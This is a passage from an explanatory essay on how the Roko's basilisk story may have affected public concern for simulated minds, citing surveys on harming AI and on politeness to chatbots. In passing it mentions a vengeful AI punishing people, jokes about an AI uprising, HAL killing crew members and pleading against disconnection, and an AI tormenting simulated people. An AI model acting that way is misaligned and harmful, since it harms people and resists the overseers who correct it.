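Ozy Frantz, another blogger in the same circles, published a reply in April 2015. A reader recommended it to Hurford, saying it didn't necessarily disagree with him but pointed out serious limitations in the idea. Other readers objected that nobody has a single budget, because audiences differ in what they find strange. One, who sometimes wore a dress in public, found that this made a good impression on socially progressive people, who were the most likely to listen anyway. Another suggested that a vegan effective altruist could interest other vegans in effective altruism more easily than a meat-eater could, since people who share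 one unusual belief will listen more patiently to the next. Vegans might also be a good audience for concern about simulated minds. They are used to defending creatures whose suffering other people ignore, and a story about a vengeful AI needn't affect their opinion either way.

Katja Grace accepts that being odd often has drawbacks, but in *The economy of weirdness* she describes several ways it can help. If 90% of people dislike something about you and the other 10% like it, that is bad when you need everyone to think you are basically all right, but it can be very good when you need a few people to like you a lot, for instance to fund an experimental research organisation. Research on digital minds could survive on a few enthusiasts, some of whom might even have found the subject through the basilisk, but a law to protect digital minds would need the support of many people who don't enjoy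 strange ideas.

Grace also warns anyone who wants to spread an opinion as well as be liked that people who dislike you will often come to associate your opinions with that dislike. If the basilisk did harm the reputation of concern for simulated minds, this is probably how. Outsiders would only have needed to remember that the same people talked about the basilisk and digital suffering, without thinking that the first was evidence against the second.

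She also thinks an explanation can undo some of the harm. An interviewer may assume that a job applicant in a torn shirt knows nothing about social customs, but drops that assumption if the applicant apologises and says the shirt caught on a shrubbery on the way in. LessWrong published no explanation of its own until 2015, and by then many outsiders had got their first impression from Slate.

In *Spend Writing Weirdness Points Well*, Gwern, the LessWrong member who thought that reports of fear were exaggerated, observes that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky write about "many of the same exact ideas", yet only Yudkowsky became the target of mocking plays, videos and novels. Gwern thinks a writer with very unfamiliar ideas should present them in as dry and standard a form as possible, and that Bostrom gained enormously from his association with the University of Oxford. Gwern's comparison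 can be applied to simulated minds, because mind crime is one of the ideas the two men share. Bostrom discussed it in *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, the year of Slate's article. If Gwern is right, people were reacting more to Yudkowsky's manner than to his subjects, and concern for simulated minds could escape ridicule when a professor expressed it.

The comparison is imperfect because Bostrom differed from Yudkowsky in much besides his prose, and he never drew wide attention to a topic by trying to ban it. Gwern's other example, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is also only partly reassuring. Gwern calls him probably the most disliked researcher in deep learning, the method behind today's AI, but people use the techniques he helped develop because they work. Nobody can show in the same way that a simulated person deserves protection, so acceptance of that idea depends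 much more on whether people trust whoever proposes it.

### What people think about harming an AI

The available research suggests that the public does not see cruelty to machines as a silly thing to worry about, as it might have if ridicule of the basilisk had spread very widely. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reviews earlier work and concludes that both experts and the public appear to oppose treating artificial entities cruelly. There is some support for giving them what they need to keep running, such as energy and software updates, but very little for political rights such as voting. People want more protection for an AI that has experiences than for AI in general, but the difference is smaller than one might expect.

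In an experiment by Allen and Caviola, participants could earn more money by harming an AI. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes them as reluctant because they harmed it in only about 1.8 of the three rounds on average, though that is still 60% of their opportunities. It is more interesting that they held back at all, since they didn't think the AI was sentient. Many explained that harming it was "just wrong", would reflect bad character, or suggested a broader tendency to harm others.

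These participants disapproved of cruelty without believing that the victim could feel it. If many people think like this, a story could make simulated feelings seem absurd without changing their disapproval of cruelty. Conversely, *The Societal Response* points out that people could believe an AI was sentient and still not care what happened to it, as many do with animals. A reader could learn from the basilisk that a copy might suffer and still not want to do anything about it.

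Experts expect public opinion to be divided. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked them what proportion of citizens will believe that digital minds "should be granted basic harm protection". Fifty of the 67 participants answered, and their median forecast was 50%. Forecasts varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. Their reasons for expecting support included a general aversion to suffering, direct contact with digital minds that seem sentient, and the persuasive power of an appeal in human language. Some thought that richer societies would be more willing to pay for AI welfare, as a kind of luxury.

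None of these results isolates the effect of the basilisk, because they don't compare people who know the story with people who don't and have no baseline from before July 2010. Fluent chatbots have also appeared since then, and have probably affected opinion far more than any forum post. Most of the questions are about robots and AI systems in general, whereas the basilisk's victim is a copy of a human being. Someone who thinks a chatbot could never suffer could easily believe that a simulated brain would.

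The effect would also be hard to see in an ordinary poll. Suppose 5% of Americans know the story, and hearing it lowered their support for protecting digital minds by ten percentage points. National support would fall by only half a point, while a random sample of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about two points. Pollsters could ask who had heard of the basilisk, but only about 100 people in the sample would say yes. The margin of error on the difference between them and everybody else would be about ten points, as large as the effect.

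Even a clear difference in views between people who know the basilisk and people who don't could have another cause. Those who know it are more likely to have read LessWrong or a lot of science fiction, and may have had opinions about simulated minds before they heard of Roko.

An experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could find people who have never heard of the basilisk and randomly assign them to read the version with tortured copies, a version without copies, or an unrelated story. Then they could ask everyone whether a simulated person deserves protection. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between any two groups would be a little over four percentage points. But the experiment would measure only the effect of reading the story once, not what years of jokes have done to the reputation of people who study digital minds.

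### Being polite in case of an uprising

Many people who have never heard of Roko know a milder joke, that you should say "please" to your chatbot so it spares you when the machines take over. On MetaFilter in 2014, one member welcomed "our new AI overlords" and offered to help round up other humans. The member was adapting a newsreader's speech to giant ants in a 1994 episode of *The Simpsons*, so the joke of flattering one's future conquerors was already old. Another member wanted the AI to know that they had been "amongst the first to sign up for a monthly subscription".

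Unlike Roko's AI, the chatbot in the joke punishes people because it resents their rudeness. Resentment requires something like a mind, so in that respect the joke takes the machine's point of view more seriously than Roko's post does.

But it still replaces concern for the machine with fear for oneself. The person in the joke is polite to protect herself, and would have no reason to continue if she learned that the chatbot could never retaliate, however much it suffered. The simulated beings that Yudkowsky worried about in his writing on mind crime are helpless. An AI could create a person inside a computer, hurt her and delete her, and she would never be able to retaliate, so fear of revenge gives people no reason to protect her.

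Surveys suggest that only a minority of people who are polite to AI have its revenge in mind, even as a joke. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports a December 2024 survey of 510 Americans and 518 Britons by its publisher, Future. Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI* reports an online survey of 2,000 Americans from June 2024.

| Survey | Reason for being polite | Share of polite users |
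|---|---|---|
| TechRadar, US | It is nice to say please and thank you | 82% |
| TechRadar, US | In case of an AI uprising | 18% |
| TechRadar, UK | It is the right thing to do | 83% |
| TechRadar, UK | Worry about a robot uprising | 17% |
| Talker Research, US | "It's just my way" | 68% |
| Talker Research, US | Everyone deserves manners, human or not | 29% |

In TechRadar's figures, the two reasons for being polite add up to 100% in each country, so people probably had only those two to choose from. Someone who says "please" to get better answers would have had to pick one of them. TechRadar also reports that 12% of respondents are polite because they fear an uprising. By its own numbers, this is 12% of AI users, who made up only about half of the sample, so the group is roughly 60 of the 1,028 people surveyed. TWICE's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants* calls their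 fear "tongue-in-cheek" and says that the share had dropped since the previous survey. The survey answers don't show how many of the 60 were joking.

A larger share of respondents to Talker Research's survey, 39%, thought that people's past behaviour towards AI would one day "be taken into account somehow". This might reflect fear of a vengeful machine, but the wording is so vague that it could also cover an employer reading old chat logs or a judgement by future generations. When asked directly about AI, 48% said that it deserves politeness. Another 27% agreed, in a separate question, that it was fine to be rude to things like Alexa because "they have no feelings", and men were considerably more likely than women to think so. The respondents had volunteered for online surveys for small rewards, so the percentages may not hold for Americans in general.

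Some polls measure politeness to AI but not the motives for it, so their results shouldn't be read as support for AI welfare. YouGov's *Do you think people should be polite to AI chatbots* (2025) surveyed 3,516 American adults. In another YouGov survey a few months later, of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, 43% said they regularly use "please" or "thank you" with AI, according to KnowTechie.

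People have reasons to be polite to AI that have nothing to do with its feelings or its revenge. In a Talker Research poll of 2,000 American office workers who use AI, commissioned by TripleTen, 86% said "please" and "thank you" to it. One respondent thought AI is more likely to respond correctly to a polite request. Another didn't want to make a habit of being rude, even to a robot, because "it might carry over". Ben Wood, an analyst quoted by TechRadar, has the same worry about society as a whole. Amazon acted on a similar worry in 2018, when it introduced a feature that rewarded children for saying "please" to its voice assistant.

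There is little sign that Roko influenced the uprising joke. John-Anthony Disotto, who writes about AI for TechRadar, suspects that many users are subconsciously scared of the future, and the story he mentions is the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. People remember its computer, HAL, for killing most of the crew. In a later scene, the surviving astronaut disconnects HAL piece by piece while it tells him it is afraid.
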